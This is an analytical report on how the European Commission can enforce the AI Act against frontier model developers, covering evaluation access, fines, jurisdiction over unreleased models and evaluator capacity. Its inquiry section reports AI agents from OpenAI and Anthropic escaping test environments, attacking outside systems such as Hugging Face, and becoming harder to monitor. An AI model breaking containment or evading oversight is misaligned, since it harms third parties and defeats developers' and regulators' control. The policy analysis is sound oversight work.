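The Act itself mentions only access through APIs (the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026. By its own terms, it came into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers began.

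Article 2 of this regulation is remarkably broad. Depending on the aim of the evaluation, access may include:

- the API and "internal access"
- the source code and the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system during an interaction

The Commission can ask for anything from black-box to white-box access. That access may match or exceed what the developer gives its own employees.

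The regulation requires the developer to ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation, though it does not mention helpful-only models. If the evaluation aims to find out what a determined attacker could do with the model, a filter that blocks every relevant question is such a constraint. The Commission would have a good argument for demanding a version without the filter, particularly if the company's own safety staff use one. It is less clear whether the Commission could make a developer train a helpful-only version that did not yet exist, because the text concerns access to a model, not the creation of another one.

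The regulation does not require a developer to send its weights to the Commission, and the reference to hosting infrastructure suggests that evaluators might often work on the developer's servers. The Commission can therefore have a legal right to the deepest access and still depend on an American company's servers to exercise it.

The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. It can also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how much it can process in a given time). An agent test may involve thousands of model calls, so without these minimums a developer might formally comply by offering a connection too slow to be useful. The developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons, and the Commission then considers whether the delay would harm the investigation.

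The Commission can also require the developer to disable logging of the Commission's access where necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. With logs, a developer could learn which questions the evaluators ask and adjust the model to them. It could also learn which attacks worry European governments, which may itself be sensitive information. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft would have let the Commission require logging measures to be disabled "and removed". The final text includes only "disable".

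Developers can reasonably object to this because logs help them notice when someone steals or misuses a model, and a model without safeguards is the one they would most want to monitor. The regulation only partly addresses this concern, by requiring experts working for the Commission to follow their own security protocols.

### Who may carry out the tests

The Commission can use outside experts for an evaluation. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, draw up a standing list after a public call, or hire experts under the EU's procurement rules. The regulation doesn't require them to be European, although a particular call for experts could.

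Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer in question or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify the expert. But organisations that test frontier models have often gained their experience by working for the companies that build them, so a strict reading of independence could exclude some of the people who know most about the task. The developer would have grounds to complain if the Commission took a lenient view.

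The developer may submit reasoned objections to an expert but has no veto. The Commission ends an appointment over such objections only if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the criteria. The Commission can also dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt or who has failed to protect confidential information.

### Changing a model or taking it off the market

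Once the Commission has found a problem, it can use Article 93 to request that a developer take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. It can also request that the developer reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* page uses the word "request", but a developer that ignores such a request can be fined.

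The Commission's power to request compliance measures refers to Articles 53 and 54 but not to Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can fine a developer that neglects those duties, but it can demand specific mitigation of a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". One of its main remedies therefore depends on the ability to test models.

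The power to restrict or withdraw a model has no such condition; the Commission need only consider the step "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this wording would let it order a withdrawal without an evaluation, for example because a developer had refused access. A court would probably still want convincing evidence before accepting such a severe measure. Recall would achieve little against an open-weight model, since the developer cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

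The case can end sooner if the developer offers during a structured dialogue to take on commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. If the developer then breaks them, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures under Article 5 of the implementing regulation before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It must find a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. It therefore cannot use these measures against a dangerous model if the developer appears to have followed the rules.

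The power to order interim measures may be open to challenge. The regulation cites two provisions of the Act as its legal basis, one on arrangements for evaluations and the other on procedure for fines. Neither mentions interim measures, nor does Article 93. A developer whose model the Commission had blocked could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that Parliament and the member states never granted. The grounds for a fine also don't specifically include disobeying an interim order.

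### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists the maximum fine as 3 percent of the developer's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit therefore applies to developers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover in the preceding year | 3 percent of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
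| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

For a company with turnover below €500 million, the fixed amount of €15 million can be much more than 3 percent of turnover. At €100 million, it is 15 percent. For a fast-growing company, the ceiling can be less than 3 percent of current turnover, because it is calculated from last year's figure. If turnover doubles from €20 billion to €40 billion, the ceiling of €600 million is only 1.5 percent of current turnover.

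The Commission can fine a developer that has, intentionally or negligently, done any of the following:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- ignored a request for information, or answered it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93
- failed to give access for an evaluation under Article 92

A developer can thus be fined as much for withholding a model as for breaking the safety rules. The articles contain no exemption for a developer whose government forbids it from giving access. The Commission would presumably have to consider such an order when judging the gravity of the refusal and whether a fine was proportionate.

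Before it decides, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The draft had allowed 14 days. The developer can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for access, restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

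These periods are long compared with the time between model releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 about five months after Fable 5, so a developer that resisted an access decision might well have replaced the model before the case ended. Regulators often deal with such resistance through daily penalties that grow until the company complies. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules for calculating the amount, but the sentence that empowers the Commission provides only for fines and sets no daily rate.

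### Inspections, and what the Commission has used so far

The Commission cannot inspect a model developer's premises under these rules. Neither Articles 91 to 93 nor the implementing regulation gives its officials a right to enter an office or data centre, seize equipment or question staff there. The Commission does have inspection powers under EU competition law and the Digital Services Act. National authorities must help the AI Office with inspections, but these concern AI systems, not models.

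"Internal access" and access to hosting infrastructure come closest to an inspection. In practice, they might involve evaluators working at a company's offices, if the company agreed. But if an American developer refused access, the Commission could respond only with a fine or a restriction on the European market.

No evaluation under Article 92 appears to have become public by December 2026. Martino Lena, writing three months after enforcement began, lists evaluations among the Commission's powers but gives no example of one. The Act does not oblige the Commission to announce an evaluation when it starts, so a confidential one is possible. ENISA's reported tests of two American models were probably cybersecurity work, not Article 92 evaluations. The Commission's broadest access rights over frontier models are still untested, both technically and in court.

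## Does EU law reach models that are still in testing or kept off the European market?

The Commission can demand documents, access or a withdrawal only if the AI Act applies to the model. The Act applies to any model on sale in Europe, wherever the developer has its headquarters. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in a speech in Dublin on 14 October 2026 that the rules cover every advanced model on the European market, whether its provider is in Beijing, Shanghai or San Francisco (ECO, *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno*, 2026).

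The law is less clear about models that are not yet on sale or that the developer never offers to Europeans. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside organisations' computer systems during testing. The Commission's inquiry into those incidents became the first test of how far the Act reaches.

### What the Act says about testing

The AI Act takes its basic concepts from EU product law. It applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Article 3 defines placing on the market as the "first making available" of a model there. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays for it.

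Article 2(8) of the Act as adopted in 2024 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model is on the market or in service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model similarly excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before release.

This makes sense for most products, because a faulty machine in a laboratory endangers few people outside it. It suits frontier models less well, because a developer may run a model internally for months before selling it, and during that time the model can escape its test environment or a thief can copy its weights.

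The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data. An agent that accidentally escaped onto the internet would fit that definition poorly, even though it would be operating in the real world.

Other passages favour a wider reading. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations under this Regulation". A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it, and this one mainly concerns companies that use their own models in their own products.

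### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to officials on 31 July, both companies told the Commission about the summer's incidents before the public learned of them. But Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that the Commission admitted OpenAI had filed no report on an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. The Commission considered that report mandatory, so it evidently believes the reporting duty covers at least some incidents in testing.

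The AI Office then sent its first formal requests for information, on 29 August according to Mondaq or 26 August according to some other reports. It sent separate requests about safety and copyright, and the copyright requests have no bearing on the incidents. Virkkunen said that about ten developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions and about 20 companies received the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq counts more than 30 companies for copyright alone, but The New Indian Express counts over 30 for all the requests together, which fits Virkkunen's numbers better.

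Virkkunen described the safety requests to the Scientific Panel on 9 October. They covered security, external evaluation and monitoring models after release, and included a question about whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). TVN24 reported that the Commission also sent the companies guidance on carrying out an external evaluation.

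In Dublin five days later, Virkkunen said the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" but did not name the companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic the same day. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing the Euronews report, says both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office judged insufficient.

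Accounts differ on when the office first asked specifically about the incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* gives October. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the specific questions had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November. Her account is more direct, and she described these questions as a follow-up to the general request, which the companies had already answered.

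The office asked about every case of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety and security practices. Members of the Scientific Panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

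Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the office needed a second round because it had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A request for information cannot solve that problem, because a developer can only report what it has noticed.

### Does an escape bring a model within the Act?

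The Commission's broadest claim, which it made to Soares, is that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On that view, a developer that plans to sell a model in Europe must manage the model's risks while still training it. Article 55's reference to development supports this reading.

An unnamed Commission official took a narrower view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and then affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said similarly in The New Indian Express that the law applies "starting from the testing phase" if a provider's loss of control affects the EU's internal market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a worldwide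 platform for sharing AI models, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He considers it a stretch to say that a company has put into service an agent that escaped from a test, and said the Act was not written with this problem in mind. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, however, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office's powers extend to testing, and that using them against unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

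Scannell's argument about escapes is stronger, at least on the wording of the AI Act. Supplying a model commercially is a deliberate act, and a company whose agent breaks out hasn't supplied it to anyone. The comparison with a virus is a good reason to want a law that covers escapes, but it doesn't show that the AI Act does. EU competition law lets the Commission act against conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU, as the Court of Justice accepted in its 2017 judgment on the chipmaker Intel. The AI Act's rules for models have no comparable test.

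But the Commission may not need to win that argument, because OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models with systemic risk in Europe and have both signed the Code of Practice. If agents broke out because a company assessed its risks badly or secured its systems poorly, the same failings may affect the models it sells. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then use the test as evidence of whether the company met its duties for its commercial models, which is much easier to defend than regulating the test itself.

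That route works best when the model is already on sale or reaches the market later. It is harder to use when the developer abandons the model after the incident. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that providers can say they have shut a model down and now use a different one. He suggests that regulators clarify what precautions they could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until the developer fixes the safety problems.

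According to The New Indian Express, four members of the European Parliament argue that the EU's current rules do not apply to research, testing or development and leave Europeans "unprotected". One of the four, Brando Benifei, led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act. They also criticise the EU for shelving separate liability rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers accountable for harm.

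The Commission rejects the claim. Benifei has also told Soares that the AI Office can get access to models, run evaluations and recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market". This is compatible with the gap he describes before release, because those powers apply once a model has been released.

Other EU laws, including cybersecurity and data protection laws, still apply during testing. The Product Liability Directive may help victims less than it seems, since a manufacturer can argue that the product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori asks whether this defence should be enough, or whether the authorities should examine what the company did to prevent the escape. None of these laws gives the AI Office a right to test the model.

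### The state of the inquiry in December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the requests on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, the only source for that date. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

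The Commission has not announced a formal investigation or an infringement. News reports in October described it as "investigating" the companies, but they were referring to the requests, which can precede formal proceedings. In an open letter, three organisations that work on AI policy, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have urged EU leaders to go further. According to Uuk's summary, the letter calls on the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

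A decision against either company would probably lead to litigation about Article 2(8), and only the Court of Justice could settle the question definitively. Until then, developers have an incentive to answer questions about their tests while denying that the law requires them to.

### Models that stay out of Europe or arrive late

A developer can avoid most of the Act by not offering a model in the EU. The Commission then has no model on the EU market to evaluate, restrict or withdraw. Europeans still face some of the risk, because criminals elsewhere can use the model against a European hospital, and an agent that escapes in California can reach a server in Frankfurt.

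A partial withdrawal is harder to arrange. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer that wants to keep a model off the EU market must clearly exclude its distribution and use there, including in other companies' products. If a European software firm builds such a model into a product for sale in the EU anyway, the Commission treats that firm as the model's provider. The firm then takes on the provider's duties, even though it may know little about how the model works and has no version without safeguards to show anyone.

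AI companies have often released products late in Europe:

| Product | First general release | Release in the EU | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | March 2023 (US and UK) | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Claude chatbot | July 2023 (US and UK) | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI | September 2023 (US) | March 2025 | 18 months |
| OpenAI Sora | December 2024 (US and others) | February 2025 | Under 3 months |

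These delays all began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Data protection played a large part in at least two of them. Ireland's data protection authority held up Bard because Google had given it too little information, and it objected to Meta's plans to train on Europeans' posts. In 2024 Meta also withheld its new multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. These cases show that companies will delay a product over European rules, but they provide little evidence about whether companies would do so to avoid a safety evaluation.

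A late release in Europe has some advantages for the AI Office. By the time the model arrives, researchers abroad may have found its weaknesses, and the developer will have had to deal with its first incidents. But the office learns of these problems after the model has been in use elsewhere, and until the release, European companies have to defend themselves without a tool that attackers may already have.

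### Refusing access from California

A developer that sells a model in Europe and refuses to let the Commission test it is in a weaker legal position, because the Act clearly applies. The Commission can fine the developer for refusing or restrict the model. Enforcement is difficult because the model, the engineers and most of the money are in the United States.

Article 54 of the Act requires providers from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they place a general-purpose model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation, answers the AI Office's requests and cooperates with the office. If the representative has reason to believe the provider is breaching the Act, it must end its mandate and tell the office why.

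This gives the Commission a contact in Europe and possibly an early warning, but not access to the model, since the representative need not hold the weights or the server passwords. The fines in Article 101 apply to providers, so the Commission can't use that article to fine a representative for its client's refusal.

Collecting a fine would be straightforward inside the EU, because Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states' courts enforce Commission decisions that impose payments on companies. It would be much harder in the United States. California's statute on recognising foreign money judgments, for example, excludes fines and other penalties. In practice, the Commission would depend on the company's European assets and income, such as payments from European customers. A developer that wants to keep those customers has good reason to pay.

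The threat of losing the European market therefore matters more than the fine, though how much depends on the size of the company's European business. Suppose a developer earns a fifth of its worldwide turnover in the EU, at a 30 percent profit margin. Leaving would cost it 6 percent of its worldwide turnover every year, twice the maximum fine for a single infringement. If the EU accounted for only a twentieth of its turnover, leaving would cost 1.5 percent, and its threat to leave would be more credible. This calculation leaves out customers who would switch permanently to a competitor, a loss that could matter more to a fast-growing company than this year's profit.

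At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. It gave way quickly, but these changes were easy to make. Granting white-box access to an unreleased model, with the developer's logging switched off, is a far greater concession.

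Removing a leading model from the market would also have drawbacks for the Commission. European companies that had built products on the model would have to replace it, and security teams could no longer use it for defence. The developer could keep running it everywhere else, and the Commission would have given up its best leverage for getting access.

### Pressure from Washington

The US government can further discourage enforcement by threatening trade penalties. In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, President Donald Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations aimed at American technology companies. In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative named European firms that could face fees or restrictions if the EU did not change its policies. One of them was Mistral AI, Europe's best-known developer of large models.

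The Commission has continued to act against American companies despite such threats. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business, and Elon Musk's X €120 million that December under the Digital Services Act. But an EU official admitted to The New Indian Express that the EU may hesitate to use its full powers against American AI companies because Europe depends on US technology. Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase tensions with Washington.

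The Commission's questions to American companies are somewhat easier to defend politically because American authorities are examining the same incidents. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent both companies formal demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. Virkkunen also noted in Lisbon that several American states were investigating. The Commission can also point out that its August requests went to Chinese companies as well.

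The US midterm elections in November changed the situation less than some in Brussels had hoped. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and the Financial Times reported, according to Uuk, that the EU was renewing its push for a global agreement on AI. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening to raise the subject with Congress but expected this to take time. The US president still has considerable power to impose tariffs without a new vote in Congress, so the Commission must still consider possible retaliation when it decides whether to open the two cases.

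## Do European bodies have the staff, money and tools to test frontier models?

If a developer gives the Commission access to a model, the Commission still needs skilled testers, test materials and sometimes computers to run the model on. The AI Office has specialists and money for outside help, but little of either for the number of models it supervises. Europe has enough public computing power to test a very large model, but protecting a secret model from theft would be much harder.

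### The AI Office's staff

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

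Four months later, an AFP report in The New Indian Express put the whole office at around 125. The office is unlikely to have shrunk. The European Commission's web page on the office said "more than 125" in May 2026, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* had given the same number in 2025, so AFP probably used an old figure. Virkkunen's figure is better for mid-2026 because it comes from a formal reply to Parliament.

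Both figures include economists, administrative assistants and people who promote the European AI industry. The 40 people in the safety unit are a more relevant comparison with a testing institute.

The office has grown more slowly than planned. In February 2024 the Commission thought it would need about 100 people, Kroet reported, including 20 transferred from elsewhere in the Commission. By May the plan was to have more than 140 when the office began work in June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In early 2025 the European Business Review counted only about 85, some 30 of them working on the AI Act. Later that year the office had more than 125 and hoped to hire another 35 by December, for a total of about 160. It took about two years to reach the size planned for its first day, while the models became far more capable.

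Whether 40 people are enough depends on what the Commission wants them to do. The office sent its safety questions to about ten developers in August 2026, so the unit has roughly four people per developer, including managers. That may be enough to read each developer's safety framework, reports and incident notices.

The unit's staff would not be enough to test every new frontier model in depth. If the office wanted to test one November 2026 flagship each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for five kinds of risk, with three testers per risk for each model, it would need 45 people for several weeks. This is more than the whole unit, and would leave nobody to read the developers' reports.

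### Pay, hiring and the comparison with other institutes

The AI Office has attracted some highly qualified people. Transformer names Jan Brauner (from Oxford University and the research organisation RAND), Simon Möller (from Google) and Friederike Grosse-Holz (from UK AISI). At the time of that report, the office was having more trouble filling senior posts, including the head of the safety unit and the lead scientific adviser.

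The office's employment rules make recruitment harder. Grimm writes in *Getting frontier access* that it has rigid pay scales, takes months to hire and has to consider the balance of nationalities. EU staff rules also normally require citizenship of a member state, which excludes most British and American testers. UK AISI can hire foreigners and pay more than the British government usually does. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered up to £145,000 a year, more than half of it as an allowance for technical skills.

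According to Pralle and colleagues, UK AISI has £66 million a year in funding and priority access to computing. They also cite a report by the payroll company Rise that pay for AI safety specialists has risen 45 percent since 2023. Rise's customers may not be typical of the whole market, but even a much smaller increase would be hard to match on a fixed public pay scale.

| Body | Staff | Money | Pay and hiring |
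|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Over 140, including over 40 in the safety unit (June 2026) | €9 million tender for technical help (2025), in addition to staff costs | Fixed EU pay scales, slow hiring, national balance (June 2026) |
| INESIA (France) | Uses staff of four existing bodies (2025) | No credit line labelled AI in the draft state budget for 2027 (October 2026) | Rules of the four bodies |
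| DE-AISI (Germany) | Uses staff of BSI and BNetzA (August 2026) | Outside proposals of €50 million to €75 million or more a year (2026) | Public-sector pay, possible exemptions under debate (August 2026) |
| UK AISI | Over 150 (early 2025) | £66 million a year (August 2026) | Above normal civil-service pay, open to foreigners (June 2026) |
| CAISI (US) | Part of the standards agency NIST, whose staff it can draw on | Up to $10 million for its predecessor (fiscal year 2024) | NIST pay bands under a federal ceiling |

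CAISI's figures show that an institute with a small budget can still influence developers. But CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has its own laboratories and specialists, and it is in the same country as the companies it tests. A European body with the same budget would have neither advantage.

INESIA can likewise draw on researchers and engineers from its four members, as Decideo's *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l’Institut national pour l’évaluation* explains. Using existing staff saved time, but INESIA has no legal personality, so it can't employ people itself. Its members also have other duties that need the same engineers as a frontier evaluation.

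France's spending plans do not make clear how much money INESIA will have. In June 2026 the French prime minister promised an extra €655 million for AI in general, but according to Clubic's *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* (2026), the draft budget for 2027 has no credit line labelled AI. One investment programme in the budget has exactly €655 million for the year, less than half its 2026 figure. Clubic suggests that this may be the promised money, in which case it would hardly be new. INESIA's members could still pay for evaluations from their ordinary budgets.

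In Germany, the industry association Bitkom has asked for at least €100 million over the new institute's first two years, with secure funding afterwards. Bitkom (2026) also wants recruiting top international specialists to have absolute priority. Other proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, roughly what the British institute gets.

German law normally forbids federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Pralle and colleagues point to SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, as a precedent for an exemption. A special law lets SPRIND pay more when it decides there are compelling reasons. SPRIND can also carry 30 percent of its annual federal allocation over into later years, which would help an institute that can't predict at the start of the year which models it will have to test.

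The two authorities behind the German institute have uneven experience. The BSI knows how attackers break into computer systems. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* illustrates BNetzA's share of the work with a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late and a medical program that misses a tumour. Finding such failures takes different skills from testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

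### What the AI Office buys in

The AI Office has used outside contractors to fill some of its gaps. In May 2025 the Commission invited bids for work worth €9 million, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The money comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, and companies had until 25 August to bid (BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*).

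The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, subtitled "Technical Assistance for AI Safety", divides the work into six lots:

| Lot | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
| 2 | Offensive cyber operations |
| 3 | Loss of control |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as harm to democratic processes |
| 6 | Software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents |

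For each of the first five subjects, the contractors work out with the AI Office how a model could cause harm and at what level of capability the risk becomes serious. They then adapt published tests and develop new ones that only the Commission has. Private tests are valuable because a model may have been trained on public questions and answers, which can make it look more capable than it is. It is also harder for a developer to prepare its model for a private test.

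The contractors also write a standard procedure for assessing the results and brief the office regularly on new models and incidents. The office can order difficult evaluations when it needs them, such as uplift studies or attempts by experts to get past a model's safeguards. This means a small unit doesn't have to employ a virologist all year for a three-week test of a model's knowledge of viruses.

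The American non-profit FAR.AI leads the winning group for the first lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announces three years of work with partners SecureBio, for biological threats, and SaferAI, for risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. FAR.AI will also test models as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

The announcement came on 2 February 2026, nine months after the call for bids, which is a long time given how often new models are released. The AI Office can avoid some of this delay now that it has a contract for ordering tests, but a new kind of risk that doesn't fit one of the six lots might require another tender.

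Spread over three years, €9 million is a modest €3 million a year, or €500,000 per lot if split equally. That would pay for a few specialists and their tools. A large uplift study, with many participants and laboratory work, could use much of one lot's annual budget. UK AISI's £66 million funds a whole institute, so the two budgets aren't directly comparable, but the difference is still very large.

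### Evaluators based in the EU

Most leading organisations that test models before release appear to be outside the EU, as the Commission says. METR and FAR.AI are in California, SecureBio is in Massachusetts, Apollo Research started in London, and Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity, comes from Israel. The two government institutes with the most experience are British and American. The Commission doesn't define "leading", but any ordinary definition would give the same result.

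The contract for chemical and biological risks is similar. Of its three main partners, only SaferAI, based in Paris, is an EU organisation. It is best known for modelling risks and rating how developers manage them, and its task here is again governance and risk modelling. The Commission therefore depends on an American organisation for expertise even when it pays for the work itself. If the contractor withdraws, the Commission should at least be able to keep using the private tests, but it would have to find someone else to update them.

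The EU has evaluators. Giskard, a French company, tries to provide a more neutral view of risks such as the manipulation of information, according to LeMagIT. PRISM Eval, in Paris, builds software that automatically searches for ways around a model's safeguards. The French centre CeSIA has worked on tests of the filters meant to catch harmful requests. In Germany, TÜV AI.Lab applies the experience of the country's technical inspection companies to AI products.

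Most of this work concerns safeguards, reliability or finished products. The gap is larger in the dangerous-capability tests that developers commission before a release, where an evaluator needs specialists in attacks or pathogens, a secure workplace and the developer's trust. Developers have little reason to give unreleased models to a European company without experience in these tests, and the company can't easily gain that experience any other way. The AI Act doesn't solve this problem, because developers choose their own external evaluators.

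Cybersecurity may be the easiest field for Europe to catch up in. The European Commission believes Europe could lead there because it already has first-rate specialists. These specialists would still have to learn how to get the best performance out of a model, but their practice networks and knowledge of real attacks carry over to testing models.

### What European public bodies have published

Public bodies in the EU appear to have published few evaluations of general-purpose models, and the clearest examples provide little information about the most dangerous capabilities.

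In 2025 the European Commission and France joined the AI safety institutes of several other countries in a testing exercise. The testers put harmful requests to Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages and had both a model and human speakers grade the answers. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and the automated grading needed human checks. The exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods. The testers needed no special permission because both models were open-weight.

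In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat as sources of voting advice before a national election. It gave the chatbots the views of invented voters and compared their advice with that of established online voting guides. In 56 percent of cases the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first. Black-box access suited this test because voters see only the chatbot's answer.

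INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia with Bulgarian state funding, published a broader set of tests in 2024 with ETH Zurich and the Swiss company LatticeFlow. They translated requirements of the AI Act into benchmarks and scored twelve language models from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 0.46 on avoiding discriminatory output. Such scores make models easy to compare, but they don't show how much harm a determined person could do with a model.

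In October 2026 the Joint Research Centre and ENISA confirmed for the first time that they were testing Chinese open-weight models (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). The Joint Research Centre's study also covers leading American and European systems and examines their abilities, shortcomings and risks, but a Commission official said safety and security were not its main focus. ENISA was testing "a couple of" Chinese models and already had access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Neither body has published findings, so outsiders can't yet judge the quality of the work.

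### Enough computers to run a model

The EU hosts only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but produces 15 percent of the world's economic output, according to an AI Office report that Agenda Digitale's *Intelligenza artificiale, la via per la sovranità secondo l'AI Office* (2026) summarises. The shortage seriously handicaps companies that want to train frontier models, but testing a finished model takes far less computing capacity.

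Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Mistral's open-weight Large 4, released in October 2026, is about that size. At one byte per parameter, the weights need 1,000 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Accelerators, the chips that run large AI models, often have 80 GB each, so evaluators need at least 13 to hold the weights. At two bytes per parameter, which preserves more precision, they need 25. They also need some spare memory for the text the model is working on.

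The EU and its member states jointly fund supercomputers through the EuroHPC programme. The table shows how many of each machine's accelerators the one-byte version would occupy, based on the machines' original equipment.

| Supercomputer | Country | Accelerators (approx.) | Memory of each | Minimum for 1,000 GB | Share of machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Germany | 24,000 | 96 GB | 11 | 0.05% |
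| Leonardo | Italy | 13,800 | 64 GB | 16 | 0.12% |
| LUMI | Finland | 11,900 | 128 GB | 8 | 0.07% |
| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | 4,500 | 64 GB | 16 | 0.36% |

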